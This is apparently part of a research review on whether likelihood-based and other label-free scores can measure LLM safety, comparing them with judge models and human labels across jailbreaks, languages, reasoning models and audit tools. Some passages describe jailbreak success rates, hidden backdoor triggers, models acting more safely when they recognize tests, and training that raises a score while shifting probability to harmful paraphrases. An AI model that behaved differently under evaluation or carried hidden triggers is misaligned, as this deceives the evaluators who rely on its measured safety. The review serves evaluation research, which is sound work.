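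Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to detect harm by learning only what safe data looks like. Their method uses a model's internal activations rather than its likelihoods, so their results are indirect evidence about likelihood scores. But it faces the same difficulty of telling harmful data from data that is merely unfamiliar.

The method converts the activations at the last token of each answer into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters. The simpler of its two versions gives a new answer a high score if it lies far from the center of its nearest cluster on a selected set of features. The other version measures how well a small network fitted to that cluster can reconstruct the activations.

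The table gives AUROC values. The first three numeric columns compare the better of the two versions with a supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled unsafe examples. The last two show the simpler version's results after the researchers added harmless data from two sources absent from training.

| Model | Supervised probe | Better unsupervised version | Gap | New harmless data added | Same, after calibration |
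|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 0.188 | 0.265 | 0.986 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.035 | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.919 | 0.071 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 0.079 | 0.454 | 0.962 |

Chen and colleagues report an AUROC gap of 0.04 to 0.08 on the five larger models, but that range depends on choosing the better version for each model, which requires labels. Using the second version throughout gives gaps of 0.06 to 0.10. In practical terms, the difference is larger. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, the second version caught 45% to 72% of the unsafe ones on the larger models, while the supervised probe caught 90% to 96%.

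The new harmless data reduced the method's performance much more. On three of the six models, AUROC fell below 0.5, so the method tended to rank harmless answers as more suspicious than unsafe ones. Calibration fixed this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data.

One percent is at least 600 unsafe examples, since a single cluster for Llama 3 8B contains 60,372 of them. The calibration examples also came from the same sources as the test examples. The recovery therefore shows that a small share of labels can correct for a known shift, but it doesn't show that the method would handle a new one.

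Training a classifier on labels does not guarantee that it will withstand such shifts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, reports that a supervised safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on test data.

### New attacks and new models

The most direct evidence about likelihoods comes from Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They measured a version of the refusal margin with the sign reversed, so higher values favor compliance. This score compares average logits for tokens from 21 agreeing and 26 refusing phrases. They tested four models against three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful prompts for each combination, and used a judge model to decide which attacks succeeded.

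The table shows how well the margin before the first token separated successful attacks from failed ones, as an AUROC, with the attack success rate in parentheses.

| Model | Optimized suffix | Several-turn conversation | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 (8%) | 0.92 (5%) | 0.70 (55%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 (33%) | 0.70 (18%) | 0.79 (38%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 (57%) | 0.74 (5%) | 0.54 (80%) |
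| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 (77%) | 0.54 (40%) | 0.62 (58%) |

The same score was almost perfect in one case and no better than guessing in another. The two best results are uncertain because they rest on only five and three successful attacks. Across all 720 answers, its AUROC was 0.68. Waiting for the first five tokens raised it to 0.77, slightly above the 0.75 that a keyword search for refusals achieved.

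These figures are somewhat inflated because Park and colleagues oriented each one so that a higher value means better separation. A margin that ranked attacks backward could therefore still score above 0.5, and someone without labels would not know when to reverse the ranking.

Average margins can also rank attacks in the wrong order. For Qwen, the conversation attack produced the margin most favorable to compliance (11.97) but the lowest success rate (40%), while the optimized suffix produced the least favorable margin (7.13) and the highest success rate (77%). The template attack worked about equally often on Llama and Qwen, but its average margin was 4.43 on Llama and 7.86 on Qwen.

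Like Li and Liu, Park and colleagues warn against comparing raw margins across models. They also warn against comparing them across attacks and prompt formats. They rescale the margins using reference prompts and the average margin of successful attacks, so the rescaled measure needs a judge's labels. Prompt format also affects results for harmless requests. One rule stopped an answer if refusal did not become dominant within five tokens. It stopped answers to 46% of harmless requests written in the format of an attack, but to none of the plain harmless queries.

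### Other languages

Likelihood scores are appealing for languages in which judge models work poorly. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) used them for this reason in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They gave harmful prompts to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and computed the likelihood of standard refusals, in both English and the local language. The table shows the averages for literal translations of English prompts.

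| Language | Log-probability per token, best-matching refusal | Probability of any listed refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.280 | 0.18% |
| Hausa | −1.563 | 3.57% |
| Swahili | −1.742 | 0.22% |
| Twi | −2.512 | 0.23% |

Amharic looks safest in the first column and least safe in the second. Tokenization could explain this, since models split Amharic into more tokens. Five tokens with an average log-probability of −1.280 have a combined probability of 0.17%, while two tokens averaging −1.563 have a combined probability of 4.4%.

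Overall, the listed refusals had a probability of about 1%. The score covers only those refusals, so it doesn't support Oppong and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98% of cases. A model may refuse in other words. It may also write broken text, repeat the prompt or switch languages, as native speakers often found, and Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that these failures may lower the score. They also found coherent Swahili answers that complied with harmful requests, so the danger is real, but the score doesn't measure its size.

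Studies of written answers also find less refusal in many of these languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models often answer harmful requests in lower-resource languages even though their activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *AfriGuard* (2026), models refused unsafe prompts less often in ten African languages than in English translation, but the measured refusal rates in the African languages also depended on the evaluator.

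Changing a prompt's language doesn't always shift refusal rates in the same direction, so evaluators can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. *IndicSafe* (2026) found high refusal rates in some lower-resource South Asian languages, including 61.6% for a Mistral model in Punjabi. Refusals of harmless requests also vary by language and model. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), an Olmo model refused 6.5% of harmless requests in Amharic and 47.9% in Czech, while a Llama model refused 25.0% in Amharic and 11.3% in Czech. A high refusal score in a new language may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than better recognition of harm.

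### Harms without a stock refusal

Refusal scores measure safety only when the safe response is to decline, and for many harms it isn't. When a user shows a model a bad business plan, the safe answer is honest criticism and the harmful one is flattery. Neither begins with "I can't", so the refusal margin doesn't distinguish them. A log-probability margin could compare the two answers, but someone has to write both and decide which one is harmful.

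The evidence is limited. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of flattery with importance sampling, but used a judge model to identify it. For bad advice, Nadaf's margin rose almost as much after harmless training as after training on harmful medical and financial examples. Li and Liu, and separately Park and colleagues, tested refusal margins, while Shen and colleagues tested response entropy. These tests used harmful requests and jailbreaks, so they provide no evidence about flattery.

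They don't cover agents either. An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by editing files or sending messages. The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on what it acts on. If an agent deletes a folder without checking its contents, its probabilities are the same whether the folder holds temporary files or a company's only backup. This is an example of the impossibility argument, because only someone who inspects the folder can tell the two cases apart.

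*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* describes a similar limit in text. Its system checked whether the query was harmful and whether the trace of the model's work contained a refusal, using more than 100 patterns in 22 languages. It placed third but missed harm that appeared only in the body of the trace.

Developers are also changing what a safe answer to a dangerous request looks like. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It penalizes unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpful ones, so models learn to give partial answers without dangerous details. If a user asks how fireworks work, such a model might explain the chemistry of the colors but leave out quantities and assembly. Its answer might open with the same words as a harmful one, and a refusal margin would then show this improvement as a loss of safety.

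*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) found that even for plain refusals, a list of 22 phrases missed polite wordings and wrongly counted answers as refusals when they apologized and then complied.

### Reasoning models

*SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its response to harmful requests. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority of their responses to harmful requests began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. For the 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama, the final layer gave "Okay" a probability of 0.55, "Alright" 0.45 and "I" less than 0.005. A score that subtracts the log-probability of "Okay" from that of "I" would therefore be below −4.7, suggesting near-certain compliance.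 Yet a judge model marked only 37% of this model's responses to one set of harmful prompts as harmful.

The first token still affects what follows, even though its usual value does little to predict whether the response will be harmful. When the researchers forced responses to begin with "Safety", the share of harmful responses fell from 37% to 4% for this model and from 49% to 20% for a smaller one.

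In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which refusal or compliance is settled. They sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers after each chain. In all four models they tested, answers varied much less after the same chain than across different chains, so the prompt alone often doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

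Small differences in the wording of a reasoning chain could determine whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, one chain began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit" it, and the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another chain began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do the same, and its average was 0.98. A margin would be computed from the first few tokens, which the two openings share. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose this prompt from a group with unusually divided outcomes, so it doesn't show what usually happens. In GPT-oss 20B, the outcome emerged more gradually over the chain.

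Measuring later in the response doesn't easily solve the problem, because a position that works for one reasoning model may not work for another. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on activations to predict refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, its score stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. Yang and colleagues, using a different measure on some of the same models, found the drop at the first token of the reasoning instead. One possible reason for the difference is that Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a dangerous topic.

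### Hidden triggers and recognized tests

A backdoor is behavior trained into a model that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Suppose a model with a backdoor and a clean model assign identical probabilities on every prompt without the trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, every likelihood score will be the same for both models. Labeling their answers as harmful or safe wouldn't help, because both models would give the same answers. Guessing an arbitrary trigger is impractical because even three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁵ sequences.

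In practice, training a model to respond to a trigger could also slightly change its other probabilities, and someone with the original model might detect the difference. But harmless fine-tuning changes likelihoods too, so the difference would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a backdoor.

Safety scores can also be too high if a model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it thinks it is being tested and 60% otherwise. If it recognizes 95% of test prompts and wrongly takes 5% of real requests to be tests, evaluators would measure a refusal rate of 97%, but the rate in use would be 62%. Measuring the model's probabilities instead of its answers doesn't solve this, because the model computes those probabilities from the same recognizable prompts.

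Label-free scores may have an advantage here because a company could compute them on real conversations without anyone labeling the answers. If refusal margins were much lower on real harmful requests than on test prompts about the same subjects, the company would have reason to suspect that the test was unrealistic. It would still have to find the harmful requests and match them carefully to test prompts, since differences in wording could produce the same gap. The experiments by Li and Liu, Shen and colleagues, and Park and colleagues did not examine planted triggers or test recognition, so we don't know how their scores would perform in either case.

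### When the score becomes the target

Training a model to improve a score can improve the score without making the model safer. Suppose a developer rewards a wide refusal margin between "I" and "Sure", and the model's answers to a dangerous request change as follows.

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 50% | 50% |
| "I can explain how", then instructions | 0% | 49% |
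| "Sure", then instructions | 50% | 1% |

The model gives dangerous instructions half the time in both cases, even though the margin rises from 0 to 4.6, which looks like a large gain in safety. Training a model to give one harmful text a low likelihood has the same problem, because the probability can move to a paraphrase. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favors whichever change raises the reward most easily. Park and colleagues exclude deliberate manipulation of the logits from the scope of their method.

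Optimizing a score can also improve safety. When Shen and colleagues trained models for low entropy, those that already refused most harmful requests became more resistant to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token to start the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning more safely. This restored the refusal signal in the model's activations at that point and cut harmful responses to direct requests from 37% to 2%. But against optimized suffixes, harmful responses fell only from 62% to 25%, and errors on a test of excessive refusal rose from 5% to 12%. Developers could not have predicted how uneven the improvement would be from the refusal signal at the start of the reasoning.

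Choosing between models by score has a milder version of the same effect. If a developer saves 50 versions during training and releases the one with the best score, part of that version's lead is probably luck. When real differences in safety and random noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, the winner's true lead will on average be about half its measured lead. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping at least one measure out of both training and selection, and by having people or a judge model check new answers from the version they choose.

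## How do label-free scores compare with judge models and human labels?

Judge models make many mistakes and people often disagree about what is harmful, so neither is a perfect standard for checking a label-free score. A judge model's errors are easier to handle, though, because an evaluator can estimate them from a sample of human labels and correct the result. A likelihood score needs similar labels before an evaluator can interpret it as a harm rate. Researchers have also compared likelihood scores with harmful behavior on fewer models than they have for one score computed from a model's internal activations.

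### How often are judge models wrong?

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, tested about 20 automatic ways of rating harmfulness. For each harmful prompt they collected four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. The harmless answers were three safe replies (a refusal, a warning and a redirection), three answers to unrelated prompts, a repetition of the prompt, and an empty agreement such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. For each prompt, a rating method earns

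points = ½ · A · (1 + B)

A is 1 if all four harmful answers outscore all three safe replies, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if they also outscore the other five harmless answers, ½ if the lowest harmful score ties with the highest of those five, and 0 if it is lower.

| Rating method | Type | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | Word overlap with a reference answer | 0.823 |
| StrongReject, using GPT-4o | Judge model with instructions | 0.750 |
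| JailbreakBench, using GPT-4o | Judge model with instructions | 0.730 |
| HarmBench classifier | Judge model trained on labels | 0.436 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Judge model trained on labels | 0.392 |
| GCG phrase list | Search for refusal phrases | 0.005 |

These scores look worse than the judges' accuracy on single answers because one mistake can reduce a prompt's score to zero. A classifier with an independent 87% chance of catching each harmful answer would catch all four on only 57% of prompts.

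The judges with instructions handled plain refusals well but rated empty agreement as too harmful. Under JailbreakBench's instructions, the judge should treat an affirmative reply without harmful details as safe, but GPT-4o gave such replies an average harm rating of 0.96 out of 1. A refusal margin has the same weakness because evaluators compute it at the first word of the answer, before it is clear whether harmful details will follow.

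ROUGE-1 recall is the share of words in a reference harmful answer that also occur in the answer being rated. Like teacher-forced scoring, it needs a harmful reference for every prompt. Its success suggests that a good reference answer carries a lot of information about harm, but the test also favored it, because an empty agreement is too short to contain many of the reference's words and an answer to an unrelated prompt uses different ones. A dangerous answer that took a different approach from the reference could score low. None of the tested methods used the likelihoods of the model that wrote the answers.

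Judges can also fail when the attack or the tested model changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and found that many judges were close to random guessing for some tested models. High accuracy on one model's ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be accurate on another model under attack.

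Superficial edits to an answer can also change its rating. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) altered answers to 200 harmful science questions in three ways. The table shows the average change in harm ratings with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

| Edit | Correct response | StrongReject | DeepReject | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change key values so the procedure fails | Lower rating | −14.7% | −12.0% | −27.3% |
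| Add irrelevant jargon, steps and citations | No change | −0.9% | +2.2% | +5.2% |
| Add safety warnings | No change | −53.7% | −1.0% | −3.8% |

Under StrongReject's instructions, disclaimers should not affect the rating, but adding warnings still cut it by more than half. A model that learned to attach warnings to dangerous instructions would therefore look much safer by this measure. Jargon had little effect on any of the three methods' ratings. Li and colleagues say it misled DeepReject, although it raised their own method's ratings more.

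### Two judges, the same answers

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) audited five widely used test suites on 26 small models (124 million to 4 billion parameters). In most of these suites, a judge labels each answer harmful (0), ambiguous (0.5) or safe (1), and the model's score is the average. For 16 of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B labeled the same answers.

| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
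|---|---|---|
| Answers labeled by both judges | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Same label | 75% | 81% |
| One judge said harmful, the other safe | 4% | 11% |
| Ambiguous, according to GPT-4o | 55% | 6% |
| Ambiguous, according to Llama | 47% | 3% |

Two judge models with 75% agreement can still produce very different harm rates. The published counts for HarmBench imply that GPT-4o marked 6.8% of the answers as harmful and Llama marked 15.6%, more than twice as many.

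Most disagreements on HarmBench involved the ambiguous label, which small models' answers often receive because they are incoherent or irrelevant. Answers were more often labeled ambiguous when they had high perplexity under GPT-2 or were unlike the prompt, so much of the score reflects how well a model writes.

How ambiguous answers are scored can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gives 30% safe, 10% harmful and 60% ambiguous answers, while model B gives 55% safe and 45% harmful ones. If safe answers score 1, ambiguous ones 0.5 and harmful ones 0, A leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If ambiguous answers count as harmful, B leads by 0.55 to 0.30. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o's labels, a model's best and worst ranks under different rules for ambiguous answers were 7.4 places apart on average. On Simple Safety Tests, where few answers were ambiguous, the average gap was less than one place.

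Any study that checks a likelihood score against a single judge has these problems too. The same score, on the same models, might correlate well with one judge's harm rates and poorly with another's.

### People disagree about harm too

Human labels are the usual standard for checking judge models, but they vary from person to person. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three annotators reviewed 76 answers that a judge had marked unsafe and 76 that it had marked safe. They rejected 5, 7 and 15 of the unsafe labels (6.6% to 19.7%), but at most 3 of the safe ones. The judge was stricter than all three annotators, and its apparent error rate depended on who checked it.

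Experts also disagree about how harmful an answer is. Li and colleagues had three doctoral candidates rate answers to 173 dangerous science questions in their own fields, spending an average of almost an hour and a half on each. Agreement on overall harmfulness was only 0.568 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was higher on two narrower ratings, how workable the instructions were (0.811) and how much they added to what is publicly available (0.768). The experts seem to have differed partly in how they weighed detailed but minor dangers against vague but catastrophic ones.

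Agreement on a combined score built from the two ratings reached 0.832, but some of it is automatic because the formula multiplies each rating by the question's severity, and everyone used the same severity levels. Three AI models had assigned those levels.

Toxicity ratings also vary with the rater's background. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings from members of the group a text targets with ratings from other people, and found statistically significant differences. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings for content about Asians. Hiring more raters from one background would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove these differences.

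One alternative is to keep the raters' disagreement in the data. *SimBench* (2025) uses DICES-990, a dataset in which 173 raters from the United States and India assessed 990 chatbot conversations, giving about 72 responses per question. With so many ratings, h(x, c) in the formula for harm probability can be the share of raters who consider an answer harmful, instead of 0 or 1. The harm probability is then the chance that a randomly chosen rater would consider a randomly sampled answer harmful. The result still depends on who the raters are, but an answer that divides them evenly counts as 0.5 instead of being labeled harmful or harmless.

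### Correcting a harm rate for judge errors

If people have labeled some of the same answers as the judge, an evaluator can estimate two error figures. The true-positive rate T is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate F is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. With a true harm rate of H,

flagged share = T · H + F · (1 − H)

and solving for H gives

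H = (flagged share − F) / (T − F)

Suppose a judge flags 4% of a model's answers, catches 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. The true rate of harmful answers is then (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 1.3%. Almost three quarters of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge correctly passes 97% of safe answers.

When harm is rare, the estimate depends mostly on F, the share of safe answers the judge wrongly flags. If the judge caught 70% of harmful answers instead of 80%, the corrected rate would rise only to 1.5%. If F were 2% instead of 3%, the corrected rate would be 2.6%, and if F were 4%, it would be zero. With 200 safe answers labeled by people, the typical error in F would be about 1.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the harm rate.

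The correction relies on the label-shift assumption, which fails if the judge's accuracy changes with the attack or tested model.

### Combining a few human labels with a judge

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate H, T and F together. They use a small set of answers labeled by both people and the judge, plus a much larger set labeled only by the judge. Their method looks for the three values that make the observed labels most probable by maximizing

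n₁₁ log(HT) + n₁₀ log(H(1 − T)) + n₀₁ log((1 − H)F) + n₀₀ log((1 − H)(1 − F)) + m₁ log Q + m₀ log(1 − Q)

Here n₁₀ is the number of answers that people called harmful and the judge called safe, and the other n's follow the same pattern. Of the answers that only the judge labeled, it flagged m₁ and passed m₀. Q is the expected flagged share from the formula above. The method uses probabilities of labels rather than texts, so it doesn't need the tested model's likelihoods.

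The new part is a constraint that keeps T and F within the 75% credible intervals given by the human labels. This prevents the method from producing implausible estimates of T and F when labels are scarce, but it introduces a small bias.

On toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, the constraint lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimates error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the largest reductions are equivalent to adding about 10% and 43% more human labels, respectively.

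The paper's theory also shows why a large number of judge labels can't replace human ones. Without outside knowledge of T and F, even an unlimited number of judge labels can reduce the variance of the estimated harm rate by at most

ρ² = (T − F)² · H(1 − H) / (Q(1 − Q))

compared with using the human labels alone. This is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones.

The formula also works for a likelihood score with a cutoff, which has true-positive and false-positive rates just as a judge does, so the two can be compared directly. The best entropy cutoff for Qwen2.5 3B had a balanced accuracy of 76.4% on answers to jailbreaks, and about 15% of those answers were harmful. The table compares the judge from the example with a cutoff that correctly classifies 76.4% of safe answers and 76.4% of harmful ones. The table's figures are calculated from the formula and are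 not in the paper.

| True harm rate | Largest variance reduction, judge (T = 80%, F = 3%) | Largest variance reduction, entropy cutoff (T = 76.4%, F = 23.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3% | 20% | 2% |

At the higher harm rate, adding the judge helps about as much as having 2.6 times as many human labels, and adding the entropy score helps about as much as having 1.2 times as many. At the lower rate, entropy is almost useless because false alarms far outnumber real cases. Entropy could still be worth computing if it takes no extra work, but it wouldn't replace the judge.

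Knowing a judge's error rates from elsewhere would help far more. With 1,000 answers labeled by people, 50,000 labeled only by the judge and a true harm rate of 1.3%, the large-sample formula gives about one-eleventh of the variance from the human labels alone. But if those rates are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, an error in F matters more than an equal error in T. At a harm rate of 1.3%, it matters about 76 times as much.

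### N-GLARE

Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, requires evaluators to attack a model, collect its answers and judge them. Two recent methods try to rank models by safety without generating answers. Both use hidden states, the activations inside a model's layers, so their results are evidence about whether evaluators can skip generation, not about whether likelihoods can measure safety.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, feed a model four sets of prepared conversations: ordinary ones (B), jailbreaks (J), plain harmful requests (P), and jailbreaks in which a stock refusal replaces the assistant's answers (R). The method then works as follows:

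1. Record the activations just before each answer would begin.
2. Use the ordinary conversations to define a normal region of activations.
3. At each point in a conversation, measure the angle between the direction in which the activations are moving and the direction that leads away from the normal region.
4. Compare the angles from two sets of conversations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Adding up the divergences over the course of the conversation gives a separation D.

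The final score averages two ratios:

score = ½ · D(J, B) / D(P, B) + ½ · min D(J, R) / max D(J, R)

The first ratio is high if the activations separate jailbreaks from ordinary conversations about as well as they separate plain harmful requests. The second compares the smallest and largest separation between jailbreaks and refusals across all stages, so it drops if the separation shrinks sharply partway through.

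Lin and colleagues say they tested over 40 models and 20 attack strategies, but their results table covers 36 models. The red-teaming comparison used 21 protocols with more than 7,000 test cases. They report that N-GLARE's score reproduces red-teaming rankings with less than 1% of the tokens and runtime. The token figure overstates the savings because it counts a pass through a whole example as a single token. Runtime is a fairer comparison and also favors N-GLARE, but someone still has to prepare the jailbreak conversations.

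N-GLARE and red-teaming rankings agree best within families of related models. Lin and colleagues report statistically significant agreement for larger groups too, but across 33 of the models in their results table, the rank correlation between the N-GLARE score and the average red-teaming result is only about 0.2. This correlation was calculated from the table and is not in the paper. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the lowest N-GLARE score of the 33 but one of the best red-teaming results, at 80 out of 100.

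Changing the jailbreak dataset also changes the ranking. Rankings from different datasets had an average Kendall correlation of 0.54, so about 23% of model pairs switched order. An evaluator comparing unrelated models could easily get the order wrong.

N-GLARE has some connection to token probabilities. Lin and colleagues measured how much next-token probability went to words resembling refusals over the course of a jailbreak. This probability correlated with the separation between jailbreaks and refusals at 0.54 to 0.70, depending on the layers. But these correlations concern changes during a conversation, so they don't show that refusal probabilities would rank models correctly.

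### SafeVec

SafeVec is a narrower method for comparing modified versions of one model. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a safety-trained reference model and find its refusal direction r much as Angell and colleagues did, by subtracting its average activation on 11 harmless prompts from its average on 11 harmful ones.

For another version M, they measure how closely its activations align with r on the harmful prompts and on 11 jailbreaks, and average the two results to get s(M). They then rescale the drop from the reference:

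d = γ · (s(reference) − s(M)) / b

RAS = 100 / (1 + exp(5(d − 0.75)))

The scale b is the typical drop among versions with an attack success rate of at least 80%, and γ adjusts for how much a given drop raises attack success in that model family. RAS stands for Refusal Alignment Score, and higher values mean closer alignment with the reference.

In tests on 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, RAS had a correlation of 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that, according to a judge, did not draw a harmful answer. The rank correlation was 0.851, and RAS ordered 127 of the 153 possible pairs (83%) the same way as the judge. This agreement is strong, but the task was fairly easy because some of the models were uncensored or had their refusal behavior deliberately removed, so the differences were often large and directly related to what RAS measures. Rankings within a family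 are also uncertain because each family had only six versions.

RAS depends on judged answers for its calibration. Setting b and γ required attack success rates for three reference models and 17 calibration models, more than the 18 models it then scored. Every reference also gets about 97.7 by construction, although the Gemma reference gave harmful answers to 23% of requests and the Llama reference to 10.6%. A high RAS therefore means that a model is close to its reference, which may itself give harmful answers.

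Alignment and behavior can diverge in some versions. On plain harmful requests, an uncensored Llama model had an alignment of 0.064 and an attack success rate of 94%, while Nvidia's Nemotron Nano had an alignment of 0.074 and a rate of 28%.

Huang and colleagues report that scoring five models is 3.2 to 80.5 times faster than generating and judging answers. This comparison assumes someone has already judged the reference and calibration models. If judging those takes as much computing time as judging any other model, RAS would save time only from about the eleventh Llama version, or the seventh Gemma or Qwen version. It would suit a developer who saves dozens of versions during training better than a buyer choosing among three models.

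### Has any likelihood-only score had such a test?

None of the likelihood scores for refusal has had a comparable test. Park and colleagues and the study of response entropy each used four models, and Prefix Probing and SENTRY each used eight. Li and Liu measured first-token margins in three model families. Kaneko and colleagues compared likelihood scores with behavior on 28 masked language models and found little agreement, but they studied gender bias rather than refusal.

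Evidence from four models suggests that a broader test would be worthwhile. Park and colleagues found that, for most combinations of model and attack, refusal margins moved as expected relative to a refusal direction in the hidden states. Margins may therefore contain some of the information that SafeVec reads, while requiring less access to the model. But Park and colleagues compared answers rather than models, and a score that detects successful attacks on one model might not rank different models correctly.

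A broader test would have to account for differences in tokenizers and refusal wording. Researchers could follow SafeVec by subtracting the margin of a safety-trained reference model from the same family and testing the result on versions not used for calibration. They should include harmlessly fine-tuned versions as controls.

### Validating a score without ground truth

For languages and sectors without human labels, Gautam and colleagues proposed three tests in May 2026 that a safety score should pass before anyone uses it to compare models. They applied the tests to SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays a user over several turns, the tested model answers, and a judge rates the conversation. For N scenarios, the score is

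score = 100/(4N) · Σᵢ sᵢ

where s runs from 0 for a critical failure to 4 for a safe result.

A valid score should first distinguish between models known to differ in safety, in this case intact models and copies without refusal behavior. On eight Norwegian scenarios, with the two larger local models as judge and auditor, the AUROC was at least 0.89 for every tested model size and 1.00 for some.

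The score should also depend mainly on the tested model. For this test, the researchers varied the tested model, the auditor and the judge, and computed partial η² for each:

partial η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The values were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They don't have to add up to 1 because each factor has its own denominator. The tested model mattered most, but the choice of auditor and judge clearly mattered too.

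Finally, the score should be stable when evaluators repeat the test. For intact models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed from it by only 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are enough, but this drop would occur with any score, however noisy, because leaving out one of ten runs always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from it. If the runs roughly follow a bell curve, a ten-run average has a typical error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a 20-point gap between two models but not a 5-point gap.

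The judge model is a weak point because it can miss severe failures. The researchers took the cases that GPT-5 rated as critical or high in severity and checked how often smaller judges rated them low or passed them. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, missed 44%. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters missed about 10%, and GPT-5 missed 4% when it rated the cases again. These rates measure disagreement with GPT-5's original ratings, so they exclude any failures that GPT-5 also overlooked.

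Passing all three tests doesn't show that a score reflects safety in real use. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experts in each field to decide whether the scenarios cover the right dangers. Removing refusal is also only one way to make a model unsafe, so a score that detects it perfectly could still miss bad medical advice.

### The Norwegian comparison

Gautam and colleagues then used SimpleAudit to compare Borealis and Gemma 3, two families of models that a Norwegian public agency might run locally. They used 36 scenarios and ten runs per model. The Gemma scores in the table are calculated from the Borealis scores and the published differences.

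| Size | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score (derived) | Difference in critical failures (Borealis minus Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.6 | 3.8 | −2.5 points |
| 4B | 27.9 | 13.7 | −23.9 points |
| 12B | 42.3 | 35.3 | −4.7 points |
| 27B | 43.7 | 37.7 | −7.5 points |

Borealis scored higher at every size, although the gap at 1B was within the normal variation between runs. But in scenarios about language, the two families scored about the same, and Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes. An agency mainly concerned with language might therefore prefer Gemma.

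A comparison also can't show whether the better family is good enough. The best Borealis model passed only 21.7% of scenarios and failed critically in 15.3%. The agency would have to decide separately whether to use either family.

### Putting a likelihood score through the same tests

Unlike SimpleAudit, the three tests don't need a judge. An evaluator could apply them to a refusal margin, but would need to make some changes because a margin would pass the original versions too easily.

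A margin would almost certainly distinguish an intact model from a copy without refusal behavior, but this test could be circular, because researchers may use refusal-token probabilities to choose the best edit for removing that behavior, as Arditi and colleagues did. A better comparison would add a model trained on harmful medical advice and a control trained on sound advice. The score should separate those two models but hardly change between the original model and the control. Raw likelihoods would be poorly suited to this test, since Nadaf found that they shifted almost as much after benign training as after harmful training.

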